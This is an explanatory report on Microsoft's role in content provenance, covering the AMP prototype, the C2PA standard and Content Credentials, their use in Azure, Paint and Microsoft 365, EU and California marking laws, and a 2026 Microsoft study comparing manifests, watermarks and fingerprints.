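# Microsoft, C2PA and content provenance

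## From Microsoft's research to the C2PA standard, 2019 to 2022

Content provenance is the origin and editing history of a piece of media, and the methods for recording them. Microsoft began research on such methods in 2019. In 2021 it founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) with Adobe, the BBC, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and Truepic, a photo-verification company. The coalition publishes an open technical standard for signed provenance records, known publicly as Content Credentials. Cameras, editing programs and AI image generators can attach such a record to a file, and other software can read it to show where the file came from and how it was changed.

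The work began with worry about synthetic media (images, video, audio or text that AI generates or alters), especially deepfakes, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. In an account Microsoft published in February 2021, its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, described watching several deepfakes of political leaders with the director of a major news organisation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. The director asked, "What can we do?" Horvitz sketched a scheme that combined watermarks, strong security and a record of permitted changes. A team at Microsoft Research then worked it out on a whiteboard, attacking its own designs as it went.

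The obvious alternative was software that recognises fakes. In *AMP* (January 2020), England, Malvar and colleagues wrote that detection might help in the short term but was "destined to fail" as fakes improved. Detectors look for flaws. One from 2018 picked out deepfakes in which the person never blinked, a flaw that lasts only until someone builds a better generator. The team ran no experiment to support their forecast. But their own proposal does not depend on how good fakes become, because it checks whether a file came from a known publisher.

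### The building blocks

A hash is a short value that software computes from a file. Microsoft's system used a common method, SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so anyone who has the original hash can tell whether a copy is identical. But a forger can also compute hashes, so a hash needs a signature.

A digital signature depends on two matching keys, one that the publisher keeps private and one that it makes public. Software signs the hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key made the signature. A signing certificate links the public key to a named organisation, product or device. Certificate authorities issue these certificates after checking the applicant, much as they do for secure websites.

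All of this is usually stored as metadata, which is information in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date and the camera model. Software can strip metadata without changing how the picture looks. An imperceptible watermark is harder to lose because it is a signal within the picture or sound itself, which software can detect but people cannot see or hear, though it can hold very little data. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file. Software computes it from how the media looks or sounds, then searches a database of stored fingerprints for similar copies. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares this to an app that names a song from a short sample, and warns that such matches are probabilistic and that people can sometimes remove or forge watermarks.

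### AMP

AMP, short for Authentication of Media via Provenance, combined most of these pieces in one prototype. Its central element is the manifest, a signed record that the publisher creates when it releases a photograph or video. The manifest holds the hash, the publisher's identifier for the work and a copyright line. If the work draws on earlier material, the manifest also points to the manifests of its sources. England and colleagues envisaged an alliance of media organisations that would vouch for each publisher's certificate, so that a viewer who trusted the publisher could also trust the file.

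Streamed video needs more than one hash because players must check it before the whole file arrives, viewers skip around, and services change resolution mid-stream when the connection slows. AMP therefore divides a video into chunks of a few seconds and hashes each one. The manifest can list these hashes in order or use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the chunk hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains at the top. To check one chunk, a player needs only that chunk, the top value and one companion hash from each level below the top. For a ten-minute clip of 60 chunks, that is about six companion hashes.

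The team hoped that manifests would eventually be embedded in media files. In 2020 browsers and video formats did not support this, so AMP included a lookup database. A player hashes the chunks it receives, sends the hashes to the database and gets back the matching manifest. The researchers built a browser extension that did this on YouTube for any video with a registered manifest. It showed a green tick for a match and a blank icon otherwise. The extension had to download a second copy of the video to compute the hashes.

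If a platform re-encodes a video, an exact hash can't identify the new version unless someone has registered it. For that case, the publisher can add a watermark that carries an identifier, the address of the publisher's lookup service and a signature. The researchers called the watermark "fragile" because they tuned it to survive ordinary compression but break under heavier editing, such as a face swap. Finally, a consortium of publishers would govern a shared ledger that keeps a permanent list of manifest hashes. The ledger returns a signed receipt for each entry, which a player can check without contacting the ledger.

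The benchmarks mostly measure capacity. The team expected up to one billion new ledger entries a day, or 11,575 a second. In tests, the ledger sustained about 30,000 to 57,000 a second, depending on the hardware and the number of machines. Splitting the machines between the eastern United States and western Europe hardly affected throughput but raised the average delay from about 160 milliseconds to about 245.

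The estimate for the lookup database is less reliable. It assumes 10,000 publishers, each uploading 100 ten-minute clips a day, with 99 re-encoded versions of every clip. This produces 22 billion original chunks a year, or 2.2 trillion with the re-encoded versions. At 64 bytes per chunk, the paper's figure of 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a single large virtual machine, covers only the original chunks. The full set would need about 140 terabytes, spread over several machines, which the design allows.

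The researchers tested the audio watermark by hiding 1,000 bits in the soundtracks of four YouTube videos and scoring the distortion from 0 (none) to −4 (high). The average scores ranged from −0.74 to −1.51, and the researchers reported no audible distortion in preliminary experiments.

AMP also had problems that more computing power would not solve. A dishonest distributor could register a doctored video as a faithful copy of an original, and two publishers could sign the same footage. In both cases, someone would have to decide whose signature to accept. The team expected the biggest obstacle to be the years when most media would have no manifest, because viewers could not infer anything from a missing one.

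### From two projects to one coalition

This work needed publishers to be useful. The BBC was willing to work with Microsoft, which already knew people at CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times through a working group at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The four set up Project Origin to develop provenance for news. Horvitz dated its start to 2020, while C2PA gives 2019. Microsoft's *Project Origin* shows the intended result as a green or red seal in the browser, depending on whether the file still matches the publisher's registered original.

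Microsoft announced its first content provenance tools in September 2020. *New steps to combat disinformation* (Burt and Horvitz, 2020) described a tool in Azure, the company's cloud service, that let producers add hashes and certificates to a file. A separate reader, such as a browser extension, checked them and showed viewers who had produced the file. The same announcement introduced a detector, Video Authenticator, which gave a percentage chance that a photograph or video had been artificially manipulated. Microsoft presented the detector as a short-term aid for that autumn's US election, and at first offered it only through a partner organisation that would explain its limits to newsrooms and campaigns.

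Adobe had meanwhile started the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times and Twitter in late 2019. Project Origin followed a news item from publisher to viewer, while the CAI began with the image's creator, who would be able to put their name to their work and show audiences how it had changed. The two groups knew each other well. *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024) lists Microsoft, the BBC and Truepic among the participants in an early CAI white paper.

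On 22 February 2021 the six founders announced C2PA as a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that hosts work on technical standards. According to C2PA (2021), the new body would write a single specification, while the two older groups, Project Origin and the CAI, would continue working on prototypes, education and adoption. Project Origin contributed its pipeline for certifying news, and the CAI contributed its work on attribution and editing history. Truepic had built secure photo capture into smartphone hardware.

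A draft specification followed in September 2021, and C2PA (2022) released version 1.0 in January 2022. By then Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, who had worked on AMP, was the coalition's chair, and Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe led the technical working group. ITIF's *Andrew Jenks*, a speaker page at a Washington think tank, still lists Jenks as chair alongside an event in November 2025. Dan Dzuban of Sony was acting chair by March 2026, according to CEPIC's *Agenda for IPTC Media Provenance Summit now announced* (2026), and in July C2PA (2026) named Clement Wolf as chair. ITIF's *Clement Wolf* lists him as working at Google. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists Sony as co-chair in December 2026. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee during 2024, according to C2PA's *News*.

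### How a manifest works

C2PA kept AMP's manifest but changed much of the system around it. The manifest normally sits inside the file, as the AMP team had hoped, and the standard does not require a shared ledger. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses a camera as its example.

When someone takes a picture, the camera gathers a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the model of the camera or the fact that the camera created the image. One assertion must contain a hash of the image. The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a summary that C2PA calls the claim, and signs the claim with its private key. If someone later changes the image, an assertion or the claim, a hash or the signature will no longer match. The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds it in the JPEG file.

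A checking tool goes through the same links, verifying the signature, recomputing the hashes and checking the certificate's issuer against C2PA's trust list of certificate authorities. Certificates expire, so the signer can add a time-stamp from a separate authority to prove that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Software can then go on verifying the photograph indefinitely.

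In C2PA's guidance for organisations, "trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on the trust list. "Valid" means only that the record is intact, whoever signed it. A record that fails the checks is invalid. The tool may also find no Content Credentials at all.

An editing program adds a new manifest rather than updating the old one, because changing the old one would break its signature. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), the new manifest begins with an "opened" action that points to the earlier version as its parent, and then lists the edits. The program hashes the edited file and signs with its own certificate. After several edits, the file may hold a chain of manifests, but only the hash in the newest, called the active manifest, should match the file. An editor may also remove sensitive assertions,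 such as the photographer's location, from an earlier manifest. The new manifest has to record the removal, and the rules forbid removing the list of actions or the hash of the image.

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera supports C2PA and its certificate leads back to the trust list. A checker reports the file as trusted and shows the camera's record.

A picture editor at the newspaper then crops the photograph in a compatible program, which is also on the trust list. The checker again reports "trusted" and now displays two steps, the capture and the crop. The checker can confirm that the camera's signature is genuine, but it cannot recompute the camera's hash of the image because the cropped edges are no longer in the file. The reader is relying on the editing program for the link between the crop and the original.

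Next, someone opens the cropped picture in a program that does not support the standard and raises the water by a metre. If the program discards the metadata, the checker finds no Content Credentials, just as it would for a file that never had them. Uploading a picture to a social platform can also remove the metadata. If the program copies the old metadata across, the hash no longer matches and the record is invalid. Neither result shows what changed, so a slight adjustment of the brightness would have produced the same report as the false flood.

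In *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (2024), John Simmons and Joseph Winograd of Verance, a watermarking company, regard this as a serious practical weakness. They point out that changing a single bit breaks the match, and that constant warnings about innocent changes would teach people to ignore the warnings. They propose using a watermark to fetch the original manifest, and through it the original recording, so that a platform could compare the two versions. This is close to AMP's approach, and they credit AMP as the foundational work.

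The forger can also strip the metadata, open the altered picture in a compatible editor and export it with a new manifest. The signature is genuine and the hash matches, so the checker reports "trusted", with a history that starts at that editor. C2PA (2025) accepts that provenance can have gaps, and advises that people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. That is reasonable if the signer is a newspaper with a reputation to lose, but much less so if it is a program that anyone can buy.

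An unbroken provenance chain does not guarantee that a picture is truthful. The photographer may have staged the scene, or a caption outside the signed file may name the wrong town. Someone could also photograph a screen showing a synthetic image, though Sony offers a check for real, three-dimensional subjects to counter this. Under C2PA's guiding principles, restated in its specification, the standard should cover only whether provenance data is correctly formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering, not whether it is "good" or "bad".

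### Changes since version 1.0

Version 1.2, released in October 2022, gave each recorded action a field for the type of source. AI image generators now use this field to mark their output as made by a trained model, and editing programs can use it to mark a single AI-assisted change to a photograph.

Version 2.0, in January 2024, was the largest revision. It introduced C2PA's own trust list, for certificates issued to hardware and software, and removed people and organisations from the core standard. Quinn (2025), of the news-industry standards body IPTC, notes that a separate group now handles statements of identity, and that each maker of a checking tool decides whether to accept certificates from outside the official list. By default, "trusted" now means that a recognised device or program signed the file. For news, this is a large change from AMP, in which the signature was the publisher's.

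Version 2.1, in September 2024, fixed all the security flaws publicly disclosed by then and required checks on earlier manifests when a new one cites them. Version 2.2, in May 2025, added a standard way for software to recover a lost manifest from a watermark or fingerprint.

On 4 June 2025, C2PA launched its Conformance Program to check whether products implement its specifications correctly. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The program covers products that create manifests, products that check them, and certificate authorities. According to C2PA, only products that pass may receive certificates from authorities on the trust list. A checker that relies only on this list can rate files from other products no higher than "valid".

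The program uses two security levels, although slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) mention four. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that the level appears in the signing certificate. A higher level means more confidence that the product signs only what its makers intended. One copy of a product may hold a lower level than the design allows, for example if it runs on a less secure device. How much the levels prove depends on who checks them, and at first the companies largely checked themselves. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that the first phase let applicants declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and the coalition wanted to start quickly.

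By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. That is a small number compared with the more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates that C2PA reports in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). Companies may use the standard without passing, but C2PA advises buyers to ask vendors that haven't passed for a demonstration.

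Version 2.3 (December 2025) extended manifests to live video and plain text. Version 2.4 was current in July 2026. C2PA's labelling guide for that version describes a new AI disclosure assertion, which lets the maker of a generator name the model behind an image and its type.

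## Content Credentials in Microsoft's products, 2023 to 2026

The founders of C2PA had in mind publishers who want to prove that a photograph or recording is theirs. When version 1.0 of the standard came out in January 2022, few people outside research had used an AI image generator. Fourteen months later, Microsoft added one to its search engine as Bing Image Creator, built on OpenAI's DALL-E models. The standard needed little change to cover image generators because a generator, like a camera, creates the file and can sign a manifest that records the file's origin. Version 1.3 set out how to record generative AI as the source, using a vocabulary from IPTC.

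But the label now served a different purpose from a newspaper's signature on its pictures. A newspaper wants readers to see its name and will try to keep the record attached. Someone who passes off a synthetic image as a photograph wants the record gone, and the company that signed the image has no control over the file once a user has downloaded it. Labels on AI output therefore work best against honest confusion and much less well against deliberate deception.

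### The "invisible watermark" of 2023

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the labels at the company's Build conference on 23 May 2023. Okemwa (2023) reported in *Microsoft to watermark AI generated content created by Bing Image Creator* that the plan covered Bing Image Creator and Designer, Microsoft's graphic-design app. Google and Midjourney had just announced labels using the same IPTC vocabulary. According to IPTC (2023), Microsoft went further because it would also add digital certificates. Anyone can type a label into ordinary metadata, but a signature shows who added the label and when.

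The feature arrived in September. In *A new wave of innovation in Bing Chat and SwiftKey*, Microsoft promised "an invisible digital watermark" on all AI-generated images, with the date and time of creation. By then, people had made more than a billion images with Bing Image Creator. The *Bing Preview Release Notes* from late September confirmed that every new image from the tool carried the watermark.

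"Watermark" was a misleading word for a signed manifest, which is a dated statement of origin added by cryptographic methods following the C2PA specification. By February 2024 Microsoft was using the more accurate term "metadata". In *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers*, which deals with the Copilot website and Designer, the company wrote that it marks and signs images "with metadata about its source and history". None of these announcements describes a signal in the pixels. Anyone who took the September wording literally might have wrongly expected the label to survive on websites that discard metadata.

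### What an Azure manifest contains

Businesses can also reach OpenAI's image models through Azure and build them into their own products. Microsoft documents three fields in the manifest that Azure attaches to each image:

- "description" always has the value "AI Generated Image".
- "softwareAgent" is "Azure OpenAI DALL-E" for the DALL-E models and "Azure OpenAI ImageGen" for the GPT-image-1 series.
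- "when" gives the time at which Azure created the credentials.

Microsoft signs the manifest with a certificate that traces back to Azure OpenAI. A customer can check it by uploading the image to the public Content Credentials Verify page, which shows Microsoft Corporation as the issuer, along with the date and time. Developers can build the same check into their own software with open-source tools from the Content Authenticity Initiative.

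These fields identify a family of models but not the exact version. They omit the prompt and the customer's name, and they don't show whether the model generated the image from scratch or reworked a customer's photograph. If a travel company uses Azure to generate a picture of a beach for its brochure, a reader who checks the file learns that a Microsoft service generated the image on a certain day, but not that the travel company ordered it. Leaving out the customer's name protects the privacy of ordinary users, but it also means that nobody vouches for how the picture is used, since the signature only confirms which tool made it.

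Azure adds the credentials automatically, and Microsoft's documentation describes no setting that turns them off. The customer receives an ordinary image file with a manifest in its metadata. The manifest reaches the public only if the customer's software and every service that later handles the file keep it.

In May 2026 OpenAI also began to embed SynthID, an imperceptible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in its own images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for images that lose their metadata. OpenAI lists ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its own API, but not Azure, as the places where images carry SynthID. Microsoft's Azure documentation covers only the manifest. Customers therefore have no good reason to assume that an image from Azure contains the watermark, even if the same OpenAI model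 produced it.

### Microsoft's standing in the Conformance Program

The two routes also differ in their conformance status. OpenAI has passed C2PA's Conformance Program. Microsoft helped found the coalition but does not appear to have put Designer or Azure's image service through the program by December 2026. Both Microsoft products have relied on certificates from the interim trust list, which C2PA used before it had an official one.

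C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Certificates already on it work until they expire, and anything signed with them before then stays valid under the older trust rules. But C2PA encourages makers of checking tools to show these files differently from those signed by conforming products. A tool that accepts only the official list would rate intact images from Azure as "valid" and those from ChatGPT as "trusted". Most people probably don't know that the lower rating doesn't indicate tampering.

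### Campaigns, newsrooms and LinkedIn

In November 2023, ahead of a year of major elections, Microsoft also returned to the standard's original use by announcing a service that would let political campaigns sign their own photographs and videos. In February 2024 it joined 19 other companies in voluntary commitments on deceptive AI in elections. Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly* includes among these commitments blocking abusive prompts, adding metadata that identifies an image's origin, and giving candidates ways to report deepfakes of themselves. The same month, Microsoft committed in *Combating abusive AI-generated content* (2024) to removing deceptive and abusive AI content from its consumer services, including LinkedIn and its gaming network.

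Microsoft turned the signing service into a set of tools. An application in private preview let creators and publishers attach details to a work, such as who made it, when, and whether they used AI. For the public, Microsoft offered a website called Content Integrity Check and a browser extension. If a campaign signs its material, voters who think to check can confirm that a video is genuine. Signing does not help them identify a fake that never claimed to come from the campaign's tools, such as a hidden-camera hoax, which nobody would expect to carry a signature.

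In May 2024, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, began putting a "Cr" icon on images and videos that arrive with Content Credentials. Users can click the icon to see where the file came from and whether AI was involved. LinkedIn can show only credentials that are still in the file when someone uploads it, so a post without an icon might contain an unsigned photograph from an old phone or a synthetic image that has lost its manifest.

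### The laws on marking

All of this was voluntary until 2026. Article 50 of the EU AI Act then required companies that provide generators of synthetic images, audio, video or text in the EU to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied are exempt. The article prescribes no particular technology, though the Act's preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods and fingerprints as possibilities.

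Article 50 also requires those who use the systems to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Under amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in May 2026, providers of generators on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking the output.

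The California AI Transparency Act is narrower but more specific. It covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. Where feasible and reasonable, each file must contain a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation, and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. If the provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the hidden disclosure working.

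A 2025 amendment delayed the California law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027, including a ban on knowingly stripping provenance data. Makers of cameras and other recording devices will have duties from 2028.

The three fields that Microsoft documents for Azure seem to fall short of the four items California requires. They include no version number or identifier, although every C2PA manifest has its own unique label, which might meet the identifier requirement.

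### The identifier in Paint's images

Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows, gained AI image generation in 2023. Its cloud-based Image Creator attached a C2PA manifest to its images, according to Microsoft's *Use Paint Cocreator to generate AI art*. A later feature, Cocreator, generates images locally on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for AI work. Microsoft says these images also carry a manifest, and that users must sign in and stay online because its servers filter prompts for harmful content.

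In August 2026 Xusheng Li, a software developer, took the program apart and found that a component called Watermarker.dll writes an imperceptible watermark into a picture's pixels (Li, 2026, *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*). The component was already known to add a small Copilot logo, which users can switch off, to the corner of a picture. Li examined the file with an AI tool because, at 1.67 megabytes, it seemed too large for that function alone.

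Before generating an image, Paint sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns a revised prompt and a GUID, a 16-byte number long enough to be unique for practical purposes. The user's computer generates the image and checks it for unsafe content. Paint then hides the GUID in the pixels. If that step fails, Paint reports an error and the user gets no image.

The 18-byte hidden message consists of one fixed byte, the 16 bytes of the GUID and a final byte computed by adding up the GUID's bytes, which lets a reading program catch most errors. The software must place each of the message's 144 bits in the image at least three times. In a test on an artificial 512-by-512-pixel picture, the watermark changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels, about 74%, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026). The changes are too slight for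 people to notice.

CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that Li also found that Microsoft's Photos app uses the same watermarking code but can still deliver an image if the watermark fails. It adds that in one file Li captured, the C2PA manifest contained the same GUID as the pixels and listed the watermarking method as "com.microsoft.invismark.1".

That name resembles the title of a paper from Microsoft's Responsible AI group, *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024). *InvisMark* describes neural networks trained to hide watermarks in high-resolution AI images, and reports that more than 97% of the hidden bits were recovered correctly after various alterations. At 97% accuracy, a 144-bit message would still contain about four errors, so a watermark that carries an identifier needs repetition or some other form of error correction. No one has confirmed that Paint uses this method,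 so the 97% figure is not evidence of how well Paint's watermark lasts.

The server issues a new GUID for each generation, so an outsider who found the GUIDs in two pictures by the same person could not tell from them that the pictures belonged together. CyberInsider concluded that the GUID does not appear to be a lasting identifier for a user or device, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* likewise distinguishes it from the Windows device identifier that had caused a separate controversy. Office Watch went further than the analysis in calling the GUID a "per user" tag that can point back to a person.

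Microsoft might be able to trace a picture made in Paint to a user's account. Paint requires an account, and the company says it collects user and device identifiers along with prompts to prevent abuse. If it also records which GUID it issued for which request, it could match the picture to the account. Office Watch adds that Paint sends the identifier of the previous prompt with the next one, which would link the requests in a session. Li's work on the program could not show what Microsoft stores on its servers or for how long. Office Watch also presumes, without analysis, that Copilot in Microsoft 365 does the same. Neither CyberInsider nor Tom's Hardware quotes a reply from Microsoft.

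There are ordinary reasons to include such an identifier. The C2PA standard lets software use a watermark to recover a lost manifest, and a number that appears in both would suit that purpose. Li suggested a link to Article 50, while noting that the EU does not require a number specific to each prompt. California's law does require a unique identifier in the hidden disclosure, but the identifier need not be traceable to a user and could be in the metadata alone. The complaint about disclosure is better founded, because Microsoft tells Paint users about the online filtering and the manifest but, as CyberInsider notes, is less clear about the number that the filtering server issues and Paint hides in the picture.

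### Three markers in Microsoft 365

Office documents are a harder case than pictures because people keep changing them. Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint, handles images, video and audio much as Paint handles pictures. Users decide whether images get a visible watermark, and an organisation's administrators decide for video and audio. Microsoft adds information to the metadata either way. For text and documents, Microsoft (2026) describes three markers that software can read but that are invisible on the page.

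| Marker | What carries it | What happens when people edit |
|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Files that the Copilot app creates and no user has altered | The manifest may be lost |
| Office provenance marker | Word, Excel and PowerPoint files created or edited with AI assistance | The marker stays through editing and co-authoring in Microsoft 365 apps |
| Text watermark | Text from an AI model, in chats and in documents | The watermark travels with the text, but rewriting can remove it |

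Microsoft says the manifests are lost because the C2PA standard does not yet support editing and co-authoring in Office. The likely reason is that every change requires a new hash and signature. This works for a photograph, which an editor opens, crops and exports as a finished version. But a shared Word document may save every few seconds while several people type, with no obvious point where one version ends and the next begins. Signing every save would produce a very long chain of manifests, mostly for versions that nobody meant to keep.

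The Office provenance marker records much less than Content Credentials do. It is a GUID in a separate part of the document's file and includes no hash of the text, so editing the text does not make it out of date. Microsoft does not describe the marker as signed, so it lacks the protection against tampering that Content Credentials provide. It also cannot show which paragraphs came from AI.

It is unclear what the marker means, because Microsoft describes it in two ways. In one place Microsoft writes that Office adds the marker when someone creates or edits a file in a version of Office "that has AI capabilities". Elsewhere it writes that the marker means AI assisted with at least some of the file. If the first description is literally correct, Office could add the marker to a letter that a person typed without any help, and the marker would soon be in so many documents that readers would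 learn very little from it.

The text watermark is in the wording itself. A language model often has several suitable choices for the next word, and a typical watermark nudges those choices towards a pattern that a detector can recognise over a long enough passage. If Copilot drafts a report in Word and a colleague then corrects the sales figures, the Content Credentials may disappear with the first correction, while the Office marker stays in the file and the watermark stays in the paragraphs that nobody rewrote. If someone pastes one of those paragraphs into an email, only the watermark goes with it. To read the watermark, the recipient needs a detection tool from the company that made the underlying model, because Microsoft leaves detection to the model providers.

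## Microsoft's 2026 study of provenance, watermarks and fingerprints

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares manifests, imperceptible watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video. It addresses a problem with files that carry both a manifest and a watermark: either can be lost, leaving it unclear how much the remaining one proves. A Microsoft team worked on this for several months of 2025, the year before the laws on marking AI output were due to take effect. The twelve authors include Horvitz, Jenks and two of the researchers behind AMP, Paul England and Henrique Malvar. Horvitz's office ran the study under LASER, a company programme on longer-term AI safety, and Microsoft published it in February 2026.

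Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, explained the reasons for it in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. Deepfakes had become harder to tell from camera footage, and both interest in labelling tools and legal requirements to use them were growing fast. She did not want the tools "to backfire from being misunderstood or improperly used".

The team concluded that none of the three methods is reliable alone, and that the most capable attackers, such as states, will be able to defeat all three. They reached this view mainly by working through known attacks, and did not measure how often each method fails in everyday use.

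### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Who signed the file, what they stated about it, and that nobody has changed it since | A screenshot or an upload can remove it, and a signer can make false statements |
| Imperceptible watermark | That the file probably came from a certain source, with an identifier that can lead to a stored manifest | Skilled attackers can remove it or copy it into another file, and detectors make mistakes |
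| Fingerprint | That the file closely resembles one in a database | Two different files can share a fingerprint, and a small edit can change the meaning without changing the fingerprint |

Only the manifest can show that a file is an exact copy of what someone signed.

A watermark can help recover a lost manifest, but it is easier to defeat if anyone can use its detector. In an oracle attack, an attacker alters a picture slightly, submits it, checks whether the detector still finds the watermark, and repeats until it doesn't. Young and colleagues advise companies to take precautions, such as using several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public.

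Fingerprints require a large database and, for anything important, a person to review the possible matches. The team ruled them out as a basis for high-confidence results and recommended them for investigators instead.

### The 60 combinations

High-confidence validation is Microsoft's term for a check that shows a file is exactly what a trusted party signed. To find out when this is possible, the team imagined an AI generator that runs in a data centre and uses all three methods. Its operator stores a copy of every manifest, and each watermark and fingerprint leads to the matching copy. A checking tool looks for the manifest, then the watermark, then the fingerprint.

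The manifest check has three possible results: the manifest is attached and its hash matches the file, it is attached but the hash does not match, or it is missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each. The tool may find the mark and a stored manifest whose hash matches, find both but the hash does not match, find the mark but no stored manifest, fail to reach the service, or find no usable mark. Multiplying the number of results for each check gives 75 combinations, but the team listed 60 and called the list illustrative, not exhaustive.

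Twenty of the 60 combinations give high confidence. In 16 of them, the file has a valid manifest attached and the hash matches. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. Ten combinations give low confidence and 18 give the lowest level. In the remaining 12, the tool can't determine anything about where the file came from.

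The figure of 20 out of 60 is not a success rate, although The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* called these results sobering. The 16 combinations with a valid manifest are one result listed 16 times, because once the manifest passes, the watermark and fingerprint can't change the verdict. The count also doesn't measure how common each case is. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up with no confirmed origin until more companies adopt the standard.

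The list also leaves out the case where a file has a valid manifest but its watermark leads to an original that doesn't match. This could happen if a forger re-signed an altered AI image in a trusted editing program. Under the study's procedure, the tool would accept the new manifest without checking the watermark.

### One image in three conditions

Suppose someone asks a cloud service for a picture of a bridge on fire. The service hides a watermark in the pixels, computes the picture's hash, signs a manifest and stores a copy of the manifest. The watermark has to go in first, because adding it later would change the picture so that it no longer matched the hash.

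If nobody alters the file, the attached manifest passes every check, so the result is high-confidence and the tool can stop checking. If Microsoft is the signer and both the generation and the signing took place in its cloud, the team would also accept the manifest's statements as accurate.

If a program removes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged, the tool finds the watermark, reads the identifier and fetches the stored manifest. The hash in that manifest matches the file, so confidence is again high. The proof still comes from the hash and signature, since the watermark only helps the tool find the manifest.

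Finally, suppose someone adds a crowd of people trapped on the bridge and saves the picture without its manifest. The watermark survives and leads to the stored manifest, but the hash no longer matches. The tool can establish that the picture probably came from the signed one, but not whether someone added people or only darkened the sky. A forger might even have copied the watermark into an unrelated picture. A matching fingerprint would not settle this either, since a small but important edit might leave it unchanged. The result is therefore low confidence.

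This strict standard can keep useful evidence from the public. Many people who check the picture only want to know whether AI made it, and the surviving watermark is good evidence that it did. Under the study's approach, public tools would still not report the watermark, or would at least separate it clearly from a high-confidence result.

Compression by a social platform has the same effect as deliberate editing, so a watermark can restore high confidence only when the file has lost nothing but its manifest. The team did not estimate how often files lose only the manifest.

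### Reversal attacks

An accurate signature can still help someone deceive people. In the study's main example of a reversal attack, the attacker opens a real photograph in an AI tool and changes an unimportant detail. The tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified part of it. If a website reduces that record to a label such as "AI-generated", people may dismiss the whole photograph as fake.

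Young gave Microsoft the example of a photograph from a sports event in which 80% of the crowd is cheering for the home team. A rival supporter who wants to call the crowd fake could use AI to alter one person in the corner, and a simple checker would then seem to support the false claim.

The proposed remedy is to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that AI changed. Readers could then see that the edit changed one person but not the crowd. This should help when the AI tool records the area and the platform keeps the record. But readers would still have to judge whether the edit matters, since even a very small one can replace a face. And if the original had no credentials, the thumbnail shows only what someone gave to the AI tool, which might already have been fake.

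In the reverse attack, a forger generates an image, removes its marks and signs a screen capture of it with a stolen certificate, adding a statement that a camera took the picture. A checker can reject the file once someone has reported the theft and the trust list is updated. Until then, even a tool that shows only high-confidence results may present the image as a photograph.

Platforms add to the confusion by displaying the same information in different ways. Young and colleagues illustrated this with an image from Microsoft Designer. LinkedIn displayed the Content Credentials icon automatically, while the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube relied on the uploader choosing to add an AI label.

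### Signing in a data centre and on a personal computer

High confidence also depends on where signing takes place. In a data centre, users cannot tamper with the signing program, and administrators have good reason to keep it working correctly. On a personal computer, the owner is usually the administrator and can replace or alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Special hardware can stop an attacker from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an altered program from using the key.

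Someone with full control of a PC could therefore get a genuine signature on a false statement, such as a label that describes an AI image as a photograph.

Phones are easier to secure than PCs. Android and iOS can detect when an owner has taken full control of the system, and they can prove to a remote service that the signing program is running unmodified. For similar protection on PCs, developers would have to redesign most applications to run important parts in a secure enclave, an area of hardware isolated from the rest of the system. The team also considers enclaves essential for cameras that work offline.

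Sending everything to the cloud is a poor option for someone filming an atrocity where the internet is down. Young and colleagues therefore want secure signing to become widely available on ordinary devices. In the meantime, they recommend that checking tools use the security levels in C2PA certificates to warn people about weaker signatures. When they wrote, C2PA had no guidance on how to display those levels.

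### What detectors can add

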